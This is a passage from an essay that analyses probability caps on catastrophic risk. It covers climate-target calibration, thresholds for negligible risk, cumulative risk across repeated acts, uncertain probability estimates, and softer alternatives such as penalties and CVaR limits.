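The penalty also puts a figure on the risk that the target leaves in place. At the calibrated price, the total welfare loss was about 3.3 per cent of consumption. Cutting emissions accounted for 1.5 percentage points of this, and the penalty for the warming above 2°C that might still happen accounted for the other 1.8, more than the entire cost of the policy. A planner who follows the cap counts that risk as zero, because a policy with a 34 per cent chance of exceeding 2°C meets the target in full.

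Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz have repeated the comparison with a newer climate model inside MIND. *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (University of Hamburg, 2026) summarises their results, and *Beyond Cost-risk Analysis* (Avakumović, 2025) sets out the calculations. They used 20 equally likely values for the climate's response to carbon dioxide, and required warming to stay below 2°C for 13 of them, or 65 per cent. The two methods now gave almost the same policy, with emissions never differing by more than 1.3 per cent and temperatures by no more than 0.4 per cent. In the newer model, temperatures stay roughly where past emissions have put them, so the planner with a cap no longer has any late cooling to offset with extra emissions.

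Held had predicted this result. If the temperature depends only on total emissions, and people make the important decisions before it peaks, then setting climate policy amounts to choosing a total and finding the cheapest way to keep to it. The calibration gives both methods the same total, so the cheapest way to keep to it is also the same. Their agreement is useful for reinterpreting the many existing studies based on caps, but it does not show that the price is right. If governments had chosen 50 per cent or 80 per cent, economists could have found a β that matched that target just as well.

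### When the target is out of reach

The two methods lead to different choices once circumstances change, as the fixed cap and the fixed price did when benefits doubled in the square-root example. Held, Neubersch and Roth calibrated β to a 66 per cent chance of staying below 2°C with action from 2010. They then looked at what happens if the world does nothing about emissions for some years before adopting the policy that is best at that β.

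With a delay until 2030, the world has about a two-thirds chance of staying below 2.3°C, rather than 2°C. With a delay until 2050, that limit rises to 2.8°C. For every start after 2020, the best policy is to cut emissions as fast as the model allows, by 13.3 per cent a year, but the planner still does not make up for the excess emissions of the early years. A 40-year delay doubles the total welfare loss. All of the increase comes from extra warming, and the cost of cutting emissions falls.

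A planner who insisted on the cap would see the opposite pattern. The study cites an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in which waiting until 2030 roughly doubles the cost of meeting the target. After a long enough delay, no policy meets the target, and the cap gives no basis for choosing among the policies that fail. The penalty has the practical advantage of always ranking them.

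But the ranking depends on when the economist did the calibration. Someone who started in 2020 and again demanded a 66 per cent chance would need a higher β, because the same safety would cost more by then. Held notes that the method therefore needs a calibration year as well as a temperature and a probability. The choice of 2010 is partly historical, since a UN climate conference first recognised the 2°C limit in 2009. It is hard to see why the date of that conference should affect the value of avoiding a degree-year of warming.

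### Checking the price against estimated damage

Once a target has a price, one can compare the price with estimates of the harm it is supposed to prevent. Avakumović and Blanz did this with a model of the world economy that has 60 regions and 30 sectors. They estimated the losses from three effects of warming: lower crop yields, lower productivity of people working in the heat, and changes in mortality. As a percentage of world output, the losses at a temperature rise of T degrees are

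D(T) = 0.772T² + 0.301T.

They added these losses to MIND and multiplied the old penalty by a number k between 0 and 1. If the estimated damage justified the target by itself, no penalty would be needed and k would be 0. If the damage gave no reason to cut emissions, k would stay at 1. The target of 2°C with 65 per cent safety required k = 0.42, so they concluded that the three kinds of damage explain the other 58 per cent of the risk implied by the target.

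This figure is a share of the penalty's weight, not of the damage. Avakumović and Blanz also worked out what damage function would justify the target without a penalty, and got 0.896T². This function gives a loss of 3.6 per cent of output at 2°C and 8.1 per cent at 3°C, while the three estimated effects give 3.7 and 7.9 per cent. The two curves are within about 3 per cent of each other over that range, yet one makes the penalty redundant and the other leaves 42 per cent of it in place. The 58 per cent is therefore probably quite sensitive to the exact damage estimates. The weight also affects policy unevenly. Reducing k from 1 to 0.3 raises total emissions by just over 100 billion tonnes of carbon, but reducing it from 0.3 to 0 raises them by more than 200 billion.

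Under other estimates of damage, the target looks too lax or too strict. Avakumović and Blanz tried the function 1.0038T², from Howard and Sterner's review of the literature. It justified deeper cuts than the target does, with temperatures about 10 per cent lower, and no positive k could bring the policy back to 65 per cent safety, so on that estimate the target is too lax. But William Nordhaus, using the well-known DICE model, had found that the best policy would let warming exceed 3°C by the end of the century, which makes the target far too strict.

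Avakumović suspects that the target is too lax. If only three kinds of damage account for more than half of the implied risk, and the calculation omits many others, then governments should perhaps have chosen a lower temperature. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks the target sums up the expected damage. It is weaker as an account of what the German council that devised the target believed, because the council reasoned from past temperatures and did not estimate economic damage. The council therefore cannot have set the price of warming too low, although its target may still be a bad one.

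### What happens to the arbitrariness

Cost-risk analysis takes the temperature and the probability as given, so any arbitrariness in them carries over to β. The probability is even less settled now than it was in 2010, because the 2015 Paris Agreement changed the target to "well below 2°C" without attaching an official probability to it. In *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement’s limit of well below 2 °C* (2026), Lamboll and Rogelj report readings from 66 to 90 per cent and use a climate model to convert each into a median peak temperature, the level that warming is as likely to exceed as not. A 66 per cent chance of staying below 2°C corresponds to a median of 1.83°C, an 83 per cent chance to 1.63°C and a 90 per cent chance to 1.54°C. An economist could calibrate a separate β to each, and the method offers no way to choose between them.

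Lamboll and Rogelj also show that a fixed probability becomes a weaker target over time. As scientists become more certain about future warming, a planner can let the expected temperature move closer to 2°C and still have a 90 per cent chance of staying below it. Between two rounds of IPCC assessment, the median warming that corresponds to a 66 per cent chance of staying below 2°C rose from 1.83°C to 1.85°C. Lamboll and Rogelj recommend stating the target as a median of between 1.65°C and 1.8°C, which would prevent this rise, though somebody would still have to pick a number from that range.

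The placement objection therefore still applies after the conversion. Anyone who asked why the required chance should be 66 per cent and not 70 can ask why β should have the value that produces 66. But evidence about crops, heat and mortality can bear on a price per degree-year, as the dispute over damage functions shows, whereas few people would know what evidence to look for if asked to defend 66 per cent directly.

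The sharpness objection loses most of its force under the penalty, because a policy with a 65 per cent chance of success is only slightly worse than one with a 66 per cent chance, and a small saving could make up for the difference. A kink remains at 2°C, because warming from 1.9°C to 2°C adds no penalty, while warming from 2°C to 2.1°C adds β for every ten years it lasts. But a planner who adopts the penalty no longer has a cap. If cutting emissions turned out to be expensive enough, a planner using the same β would choose a policy with more than a 34 per cent chance of crossing 2°C.

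## What exactly is being limited: acts, periods, severity and estimates

Anyone who uses the 2°C target has to specify a temperature, a probability and sometimes a starting year. A cap of "1 in 10,000" leaves at least as much to specify. It could apply to each decision, to each year or to all of history. Users of the cap also have to decide how many deaths count as a catastrophe and which estimate to use when experts are unsure of the probability, so two people who agree on the number can still disagree about whether a project exceeds it.

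### Twelve releases in a year

Suppose a company releases a new version of a dangerous technology every month, and each release carries an independent risk of catastrophe of 0.9 in 10,000. A regulator who applies a cap of 1 in 10,000 to each release will approve all twelve. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.00009)^12 ≈ 0.00108,

or about 10.8 in 10,000. If the regulator applied the same cap to the whole year, the company could make one release and would have to cancel the other eleven.

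Over a century of monthly releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10 per cent, even though every release stayed within the cap. An annual cap slows this build-up of risk but does not stop it. A society that runs a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 every year has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in a century and a 63 per cent chance in 10,000 years.

Huemer rejects risk thresholds because they conflict with a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if each of two acts is permissible regardless of whether one also performs the other, then performing both is permissible. The word "regardless" excludes acts that interfere with each other. In Huemer's example, cutting either the red wire or the blue wire defuses a bomb, but cutting both sets it off. Two of the company's releases do not interfere, because each has the same risk and the same benefits whatever happens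 to the other. Each is under the cap, but together they carry a risk of 1.8 in 10,000, so a regulator who also applies the cap to pairs must forbid the combination.

A defender could apply the cap only to single releases, but the company could then get approval for a version with a risk of 1.8 in 10,000 by splitting it into two releases. The defender could instead apply the cap to whole sequences of acts. Huemer thinks this reply fails for criminal courts. Suppose the limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 1 per cent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.001 per cent. After a few million trials, they could still be almost certain to have punished somebody innocent, so a limit on the whole sequence would forbid almost any system of criminal justice.

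The objection is weaker for catastrophes. A society can survive some wrongful convictions and may have to accept them, but extinction happens only once, so people have most reason to care about the total risk. It is harder to say whose acts belong in the total. Huemer points out that if each jury counted only its own past verdicts, one jury might need to be 95 per cent sure of guilt, while another, which had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence, might need to be 99 per cent sure. Likewise, a company that had used up most of its annual allowance could not make a release that a newcomer could, so it would have a good reason to set up a subsidiary with its own allowance. Counting everyone's acts together avoids this problem, but then someone has to divide the allowance.

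Another difficulty is whether an annual cap should count risks that people have already survived. Suppose a company plans twelve monthly releases that together would exceed the cap. If the regulator counts only future risks, it would reject the whole plan in January but approve the same releases one at a time, as each earlier one proved harmless. If it also counts past risks, it may have to forbid a very valuable release in December because of a trivial one in January that can no longer hurt anyone.

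Limits on the risk to each person, like those for people living near nuclear plants, don't solve the problem either. Huemer imagines a soldier, Joe, who can end a just war in several ways. One is to shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Another is to let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If nobody may face more than a 10 per cent risk of wrongful death, Joe has to destroy a city rather than shoot the brother, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10 per cent.

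### Small risks, locally and globally

*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) describes a similar problem for the practice of ignoring very small risks, which regulators call *de minimis* risks. Ignoring a risk differs from accepting it. A patient might accept a high risk of side effects from a good medicine and still weigh that risk in the decision. A cap is a rule about which risks to accept, but much of the argument still applies.

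They first argue that no probability is negligible in every context. Even a 1 in a trillion risk of death would kill 100 million people on average if 10^20 people faced it. Whether a risk is negligible must therefore depend on how many people bear it, and someone has to decide which group to look at. In an invented example, a chemical gives each of 50 million people a 1 in a million chance of dying. In a town of 10,000 people, the chance of any death is about 1 in 100. If all 5,000 such towns treat that chance as negligible and allow the chemical, about 50 people will die.

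A local threshold can permit a virtually certain death. Lundgren and Stefánsson say that such a death cannot be negligible, so the decision should cover the whole population. But then a regulator also has to consider the long run, including other chemicals that people will introduce later. Nobody has the information to do this, so a global threshold is too difficult to apply.

Everybody bears the risk of extinction, so a limit on it doesn't require choosing a group of people, but it still requires choosing a group of decisions. A regulator who wants to keep the total risk for a century under a cap must guess what companies will propose decades from now to know how much of the allowance to save. Aven and Seif have replied that ignoring trivial risks is still useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, answered by clarifying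 their argument. Practical considerations do help the defender of a cap, because a regulator can split a century's allowance into a hundred equal annual ones without predicting anything. An equal split will waste some of the allowance, though, if the best projects come in the same few years.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose two paints for a playground differ only in that one slightly raises the risk of cancer for children with a rare condition. Someone who ignores that risk must call the paints equally good, although one is worse in some circumstances and better in none. A cap has the same problem if B(x) leaves out the harm of a catastrophe, because two projects with equal benefits and risks of zero and 0.9 in 10,000 then rank equally. The obvious fix is to choose the safer project when benefits are equal.

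### Risks that do not add up

Some philosophers have tried to make thresholds for negligible risk work, because people who give safety lexical priority need them. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that such people can make sensible decisions in risky situations. As Smith describes the proposal, they ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes and apply the priority to the rest. Someone who puts lives before headaches can then drive to a pharmacy for painkillers despite a 1 in 10 million chance of killing somebody on the way.

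Smith shows that the verdict can depend on how finely you divide the outcomes. Suppose you ignore any outcome with a probability below 1 in 5 million. A friend has a headache, and you can offer a pill from a pile of 10 million, ten of them poisonous and the rest painkillers. The chance of picking a poisonous pill is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular poisonous pill is only 1 in 10 million, so if you treat each pill as a separate outcome, you can ignore all ten. You can also ignore each painkiller, which leaves no outcomes to base a decision on.

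Lee-Stronach prevents this collapse by comparing each outcome with the most probable one and ignoring only those that are much less likely, so at least one outcome always remains. Smith replies that dividing the other outcomes more finely can still change which ones count, and so change the verdict.

A cap on the total probability of catastrophe avoids the problem of the pills, because the total is the same however one divides it. A separate limit for each cause, like the US limit for each failure condition in an airliner, still has the problem, because the protection it gives depends on how many conditions there are and how engineers separate them.

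In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) proposed defining negligible risks by their abnormality instead of their probability. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need one, such as tampered brakes or a pedestrian who ran into the road. Picking a poisonous pill at random would not need one, even if only one pill in a billion were poisonous, so on this account it is not permissible to ignore the risk of poison.

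Abnormality, unlike probability, does not shrink or grow when one divides or combines outcomes. Suppose someone who spends an hour in a quarantine ward has an 80 per cent chance of infection. The average chance of infection in any given second is about 1 in 4,500, and a visitor who ignored each second's risk would end up ignoring the whole hour's. But infection in one particular second needs no more explanation than infection at some time in the hour. If ab(X) is the abnormality of X, and X and Y cannot both happen, then

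Pr(X or Y) = Pr(X) + Pr(Y), but ab(X or Y) = min{ab(X), ab(Y)}.

This would solve the problem of the twelve releases. If a catastrophe caused by each release is abnormal enough to ignore, so is a catastrophe caused by at least one of the twelve, and a regulator who may approve each may approve them all. But the same is true of any number of releases. After about 7,700 of them, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 50 per cent, and the regulator could still ignore it. Smith admits that the theory can class a probable outcome as negligible, and finds this troubling, but adds that people can choose a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and that the theory permits them to ignore such risks but does not require it. Even so, the fact that a probable catastrophe could be ignored looks like a decisive reason not to base the limit on abnormality, since the purpose of the limit is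 to stop the probability from getting too high.

Lundgren and Stefánsson later raised three objections to the theory, and Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* tries to answer them. One is about the two paints. Smith could accept that the paints are equally good, but also suggests breaking ties with ordinary expected utility.

Another objection is that some abnormal risks are easy to deal with, such as treatable diseases. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A person with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the possibility of early Lyme disease when booking a holiday, but a person who finds a bite may not be able to ignore it.

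The remaining objection is that people should never ignore the most severe risks. Smith disagrees and gives the example of a shopper choosing between two shops. The road to one passes diplomatic buildings, so there is a minute chance of colliding with an important envoy's car, wrecking peace talks and starting a nuclear war. In an expected-value calculation, that possibility could outweigh the prices and the distance. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore it. A cap allows the same choice without appealing to abnormality, because the risk from either trip is far below any plausible limit. But if the cap covered everyone's shopping trips together, the risk of war might matter again.

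Hirvelä and Paterson have since criticised the theory, partly because, they argue, risks do "add up". Smith (2026) replies in *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* that reinterpreting the theory can avoid their criticisms "to an extent".

### Where catastrophe begins

A cap on accidents needs a threshold for severity as well as one for probability. Suppose a regulator counts an accident as a catastrophe if it kills at least 1,000 people, and caps the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. The cap then allows a project with a 1 in 100 chance of killing 999 people but rules out one with a 1.01 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000, even though the first project kills about 99 times as many people on average.

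*A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson 2024) examines the problems such lines cause for a stricter rule that Bartha, DesRoches and Steel have defended. Their rule selects the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and uses ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties.

In Stefánsson's example, a government is deciding whether to lock down in a pandemic. It regards x patients in intensive care as catastrophic, and its experts agree that without a lockdown there will be at most x − 1. The government is about to conclude that the economic gains justify staying open. Then an unreliable expert predicts x patients. Since there is some chance that this expert is right, the rule now implies that no economic gain could justify staying open, even though the new prediction is only one patient above the other experts' maximum.

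The government could avoid this by making the line vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, but its preferences would then be cyclic. In a long series of policies, each of which adds one patient and enough money to compensate, the government should prefer each policy to the one before. But by the end of the series the number of patients is clearly catastrophic, so the government should also prefer the first policy to the last.

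To break the circle, the government might say that for some pairs of neighbouring policies it is indeterminate which one to choose. If that means the government may choose either, it can still go round the circle. If it means the government may choose neither, a government with only those two policies is paralysed. The trilemma is that the rule leads to choice cycles, paralysis, or extreme weight on the smallest possible difference.

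A cap works better in the case of the unreliable expert. If there is only a 1 in a million chance that the expert is right, a government with a cap of 1 in 10,000 can stay open. But a cap also lets a tiny difference in severity decide the outcome when a harm's probability is well above the cap and its severity is just below the threshold. If the project with a 1 in 100 chance of killing 999 people had the same chance of killing 1,000, the regulator would have to reject it, whatever its benefits.

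Extinction may be an exception, because it seems to differ in kind from near-extinction. Stefánsson accepts this for the sake of argument, but allows that someone could deny it and say that only the number of people who will ever live matters. Another version of the trilemma concerns probability and also affects caps on extinction. Before the physics laboratory CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, feared that it would create a black hole and end humanity. Stefánsson thinks that they were almost certainly wrong, but that their arguments should perhaps have raised the estimated risk very slightly. If CERN had treated the risk as negligible only below an exact threshold, one more dissenting professor could have raised the estimate above that threshold and stopped the experiment, however valuable it was.

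A strict cap is open to the sharpness objection, but it avoids choice cycles because it sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable and ranks the acceptable ones by benefit. A vague cap may not avoid them. Suppose the cap is vague between 0.5 and 2 in 10,000, and a series of projects has risks that rise from 0.49 to 2.01 in 10,000, in steps of 0.01, with each project worth a billion dollars more than the one before. If such a small step never makes an acceptable project unacceptable, each project is better than its predecessor. Yet the first project is clearly acceptable and the last is clearly unacceptable, so the last is also worse than the first.

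A strict cap can also lead to paralysis when the background risk alone exceeds it. If that risk is 2 in 10,000 whatever the government does, no option, including doing nothing, meets a cap of 1 in 10,000. Bartha, DesRoches and Steel's rule would still identify the safest option, and a defender of caps could borrow it for such cases. Alternatively, the cap could apply only to the risk that a project adds, but then someone has to specify what would happen without the project.

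### Best guesses and averages

Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe directly, so a regulator has to rely on estimates. Suppose experts' best guess for a project's risk is 0.5 in 10,000, and they think the true risk is as likely to be above this median as below it. Their uncertainty is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, and one standard deviation is a factor of ten in the risk. They are therefore about 68 per cent sure that the risk is between 0.05 and 5 in 10,000.

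The median is half the cap, so the project seems to pass. But the mean of a lognormal distribution is

mean = median × exp(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, here ln 10 or about 2.3. The mean is about 14 times the median, or 7 in 10,000, so by this measure the project fails badly. (A lognormal curve gives a tiny chance to impossible risks above 1, but correcting for this hardly changes the mean.) The mean is so much higher because large errors on the high side count for more. If the true risk is ten times the median, it is 4.5 in 10,000 higher, but if it is a tenth of the median, it is only 0.45 in 10,000 lower.

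Expected-value reasoning uses the mean. If the true risk is q and the loss from a catastrophe would be V, the expected loss is qV. When q is uncertain, averaging qV over the possible values of q gives V times the mean of q. The mean is also the probability of catastrophe given everything the experts know. In 10,000 projects like this one, each with its own independent uncertainty, one should expect about seven catastrophes, not half of one. Lundgren and Stefánsson likewise say that a rational decision-maker maximises expected value relative to her expectation of the objective probabilities.

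A cap on the probability of catastrophe, taken literally, is therefore a cap on the mean. But the mean depends heavily on possibilities that the experts think unlikely, since there is only about a 1 in 8 chance that the true risk is higher than 7 in 10,000. If the experts kept their best guess but narrowed the standard deviation to a factor of three, the mean would fall to 0.9 in 10,000 and the project would pass. Two teams can thus agree on the best guess but reach different verdicts because one is more confident. A company whose project exceeds the cap might pay for research to narrow the uncertainty, but it should not expect this to lower the mean on average, because the research might also raise it.

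Some people think weak evidence calls for extra caution. Lundgren and Stefánsson give the example of two coins, one known to be fair and one with either two heads or two tails. The chance of heads is 50 per cent for both, but anyone would be much more confident of that figure for the fair coin. A cap on the mean ignores this difference. A regulator who wanted to account for it might demand 95 per cent confidence that the true risk is under the cap. The project above would then fail by even more, since there is a 5 per cent chance that its risk is over 22 in 10,000.

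Requiring confidence that a risk is below the cap can be less cautious than applying the cap to the overall probability of catastrophe. Suppose the cap is 1 in 10,000, and there is a 4 per cent chance that a project carries a 1 in 10 risk of catastrophe and a 96 per cent chance that it is harmless. The regulator can be 96 per cent confident that the risk is below the cap, so the project passes. Yet the overall probability of catastrophe is 40 in 10,000, forty times the cap.

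A usable cap needs wording more like this: "On the evidence available when the regulator decides, the mean estimate of the probability that all companies' releases in a calendar year will cause an accident with at least 1,000 deaths must not exceed 1 in 10,000. If no option meets this limit, the regulator must choose the least risky one." Even this wording does not specify whose estimate counts. Someone could raise the placement objection against the one-year period and the 1,000-death threshold as easily as against the 1 in 10,000 limit.

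### Which problems belong to caps

Uncertainty about probabilities is a problem for any rule that uses them. A government that prices a catastrophe at 500 trillion dollars would price the risk of the project above at 25 billion dollars if it used the median probability, and at about 350 billion if it used the mean. If the project is worth 100 billion, it would be approved using the median and rejected using the mean, just as it would under a cap. Expected-value theory uses the mean, but a defender of caps can use it too.

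Expected value does much better with the twelve releases. At 500 trillion dollars per catastrophe, the risk of each release has an expected cost of 45 billion dollars. If each release brings 50 billion dollars of benefit, each is worth making, and so are the twelve together, with a net value of about 60 billion dollars. The regulator therefore reaches the same verdict whether it judges them singly or as a package. Huemer recommends this solution, giving a probability p of violating a requirement the weight p × W, where W is the weight of a certain violation. For extinction, which can happen only once, the weights do not add up exactly, but the error is tiny over a year and still modest over a century.

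Expected value also faces some problems of counting. When acts affect each other's results, as with cutting the two wires, anyone has to consider them together. Stefánsson also notes that many rules of choice can have conflicting implications when each act in a series does trivial harm but the total harm is serious.

Expected value also doesn't require a border between catastrophes and other accidents. It needs values for how bad 999 deaths and 1,000 deaths are, but these can be almost the same. Caps face difficulties with severity and counting because they have a threshold, and other rules with thresholds share these difficulties. Stefánsson points out that Lee-Stronach's and Smith's ways of ignoring small risks also make a tiny difference decisive at the threshold.

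A cap on the total probability of human extinction from everyone's acts is the least exposed to these difficulties. It doesn't require choosing how many deaths count as a catastrophe, and nobody can evade it by splitting a project in two or founding a subsidiary. But it is also the hardest cap to apply, because some authority would have to add up the risks everyone is running and leave room for those not yet proposed.

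## Whether softer limits escape the objection

Under a strict cap of 1 in 10,000, the government must choose option A (a risk of 0.99 in 10,000, for 1 billion dollars) over option B (1.01 in 10,000, for 90 billion). A defender of caps could keep the limit but soften it in several ways, some of which are the strict cap in another form.

### A penalty that starts at the line

The government could replace the ban with a charge. It would choose the option with the highest

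B(x) − k(p(x) − c)² if p(x) > c, and B(x) if p(x) ≤ c.

The number k sets how steep the charge is. Suppose k is set so that the charge is 1 trillion dollars at a probability of 2 in 10,000, twice the cap. Option B exceeds the cap by a hundredth as much, so its charge is a ten-thousandth as large, or 100 million dollars. The government now chooses B, which is worth 89.9 billion dollars after the charge.

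This answers the sharpness objection, because the small increase in risk now lowers the project's score by 100 million dollars instead of ruling the project out. It does not answer the placement objection. Somebody still has to choose c, and now k as well, although moving c to 1.02 in 10,000 would change B's score by only 100 million dollars.

The jump disappears only if k is moderate. For the government to reject B, the charge at a risk of 2 in 10,000 would have to exceed $890 trillion, or about $1.1 billion for each death expected from the extra risk. The penalty also becomes more like the cap as k grows. The table shows this for the square-root example, in which the best benefit at risk p is $10 trillion × √p.

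| Charge at twice the cap | Risk the government chooses |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2.56 in 10,000 |
| $100 billion | 1.23 in 10,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1.025 in 10,000 |
| $10 trillion | 1.0025 in 10,000 |

The government always goes slightly over the limit, because the first bit of extra risk adds almost nothing to the charge. If the charge were k(p − c), without the square, the government would choose a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 for any k above the shadow price of 500 trillion dollars. That charge has no jump, but in this example it leads to the same choice as a strict cap.

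Neither penalty applies below the limit. The government would still accept a rise in the probability of catastrophe from 0.01 to 0.99 in 10,000 for one extra dollar, unless it also had a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Branda (2012), in *Chance Constrained Problems*, proved a general result about penalties and caps, which is that the two kinds of problem are "asymptotically equivalent". Branda's penalty depends on the size of a violation and not on the excess probability. The planner minimises

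f(x) + N · E[ϑ(g(x, ω))],

where f is the cost, ω stands for everything uncertain, and g is positive when an outcome violates the requirement. The function ϑ is zero if there is no violation and positive if there is one. For any permitted probability of violation, a large enough N gives solutions that respect it. The best achievable values of the two problems also bound each other, with error terms that vanish as N grows without limit and the permitted probability shrinks to zero.

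The result is useful for computation, since penalty problems are usually easier to solve, but it gives little support to a defender of caps. If the violation is a catastrophe of one fixed size, the expected penalty is a constant times p, which is an ordinary price. The equivalence guarantees little, as we can see from options S, M and R, for which no price matches the cap. Once N raises the price above 500 trillion dollars, the planner chooses S, which has no risk and so satisfies every cap. A planner with a cap of 1 in 10,000 chooses M and gains 20 billion dollars more. The two planners agree only when the cap falls below 0.9 in 10,000 and rules out M as well. Their choices therefore converge as the permitted risk approaches zero, which is close to giving safety absolute priority.

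Branda also points out that the theorem relates the best values but does not show that the solutions converge. The theorem assumes that some option has no expected violation. Branda's *Reformulation of General Chance Constrained Problems Using the Penalty Functions*, a preprint of the work, says this assumption "can be very strong". It is false for extinction, since some risk remains whatever anyone does.

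### Uncertainty about where the line is

Perhaps there is a right limit and nobody knows exactly what it is. Let F(p) be the probability that the true limit is below p, and let D be the full penalty for exceeding it. The government then maximises

B(x) − D · F(p(x)).

Suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 in 10,000. Option A has a 49 per cent chance of exceeding it and option B a 51 per cent chance, so choosing B instead of A raises the expected penalty by 2 per cent of the full penalty, D. If D is 1 trillion dollars, the increase is 20 billion dollars and the government prefers B. It would prefer A only if D were above 4.45 trillion dollars.

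This answers the sharpness objection only for someone who accepts a finite D. A person who thinks no benefit could justify exceeding the true limit must reject any option that might exceed it. For that person, uncertainty about the limit produces a strict cap at 0.5 in 10,000, the lowest value the limit could have.

One could avoid D by using a "moral parliament", where rival moral views, in this case the possible limits, have delegates in proportion to their probability. But if the majority decides, the sharp line returns at 1 in 10,000, because 51 per cent of the delegates would find A's risk acceptable and only 49 per cent would find B's acceptable.

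The objection that the limit's placement is arbitrary now applies to how probability is spread over possible limits. Suppose people agree only that the limit is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. If they spread the probability evenly over that range, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the limit is below 1 in 10,000. If they give each tenfold interval an equal share, the chance is 67 per cent. The penalty for a risk of 1 in 10,000 is almost seven times higher in the second case, and it is hard to see what evidence would favour either spread. Experts who are unsure about a project's risk can study the project, but nobody has said what they would study to learn the true value of the limit.

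*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* makes a related point about caution. If it is unclear which side of a line a being falls on, people can err on the side of treating it well. This is a reasonable response to a vague line, but the line matters as much as before, so caution does not help if the line's position was unjustified to begin with. Adding a middle category does not obviously help either. The philosopher Jeff McMahan proposed an intermediate moral status for beings near the threshold, but Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, argues that this fails to solve the problem. Adding a middle band to a cap, for risks that need special justification, would likewise create two boundaries to justify.

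Still, an arbitrary band does less damage than an arbitrary strict cap. Moving the whole band up by 0.02 in 10,000 changes B's charge by 2 per cent of D, but moving a strict cap by the same amount changes the benefit by 89 billion dollars. The remaining arbitrariness is no worse than that of V in expected value.

The more worrying problem is that every risk above the band, meaning any risk over 1.5 in 10,000, incurs the same charge, D. This same flaw led planners to give up on the 2°C target. If D were 1 trillion dollars, the government would accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction for a benefit of 2 trillion dollars.

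### Limiting the average of the worst cases

Banks and engineers often limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of a probability. CVaR is the average loss in the worst 1 − α share of cases, where the user chooses α. With α = 0.999, it is the average loss in the worst 1 in 1,000 cases. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2022) surveys the uses of CVaR and gives a formula for it when the loss takes a finite number of values.

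For a single catastrophe with a fixed loss L and a probability p of at most 1 − α, the formula reduces to

CVaR = pL / (1 − α).

The catastrophe makes up p/(1 − α) of the worst cases, and the rest involve no loss. If L is 8 billion deaths and α is 0.999, the CVaR is 792 million deaths for option A and 808 million for option B. A limit of 800 million allows A and forbids B, as does a cap of 1 in 10,000 on p. The CVaR limit therefore answers neither objection, and it requires a justification for two numbers, α and the limit itself. Once p exceeds 1 in 1,000, the CVaR stays at 8 billion deaths however much more likely extinction becomes.

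Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is useful when losses vary in size. In *Chance constrained problems*, Laguel, Malick and Van Ackooij (2021) explain that a cap on probability is equivalent to a limit on the loss at the edge of the worst cases, while CVaR averages the losses beyond that edge. The difference can be large. Royset describes 100,000 possible totals for earthquake damage around Vancouver over 50 years. About 90 per cent are no higher than 4.39 billion Canadian dollars, but the worst tenth average 28.92 billion and the largest is 373 billion. A 10 per cent cap on the chance of exceeding 4.39 billion would treat the region the same if its largest possible loss were 5 billion.

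A cap can even discourage people from spreading their risks. In another of Royset's examples, an investor has 1 million dollars to divide between two independent investments. Each has a 10 per cent chance of losing twice the amount put in, and otherwise earns a profit equal to that amount. Putting everything into one gives a 10 per cent chance of losing 2 million. Dividing the money equally reduces that chance to 1 per cent but adds an 18 per cent chance of losing half a million. A 10 per cent cap on the chance of any loss therefore allows the single investment but forbids the split. The average loss in the worst tenth of cases is 2 million dollars for the single investment and 0.65 million for the split, so the split does better on CVaR.

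CVaR also removes the need for a border between catastrophes and lesser accidents. The project with a 1 in 100 chance of killing 999 people passed a cap on the probability of accidents with at least 1,000 deaths, while the project with a 1.01 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 failed. With α = 0.999, their CVaRs are 999 deaths and 101 deaths, so the first project is now correctly rated as much worse.

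But a limit on CVaR is still a sharp limit, and it may be harder to choose than a probability. Klein Haneveld, Streutker and van der Vlerk (2009), in *An ALM model for pension funds using integrated chance constraints*, discuss a similar change for Dutch pension funds. A rule might require a fund to have at most a 5 per cent chance of its assets falling below 105 per cent of its liabilities. They call such a rule "qualitative", because it ignores the size of the shortage, and recommend limiting the expected shortage instead. They admit that this limit is generally harder to set, since a probability does not depend on the fund's size and managers are more used to thinking in probabilities.

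A better way to choose α may be to base it on how badly experts might have underestimated a risk. Royset shows that CVaR is also the expected loss calculated by a planner who distrusts the probabilities and multiplies them by up to 1/(1 − α), in whatever way makes the result worst. With α = 0.999, that planner treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction as 1 in 10. If experts knew how large their error might be, they would have a reason for a particular α, but they would still need a reason for the limit itself.

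### A line that makes only a modest difference

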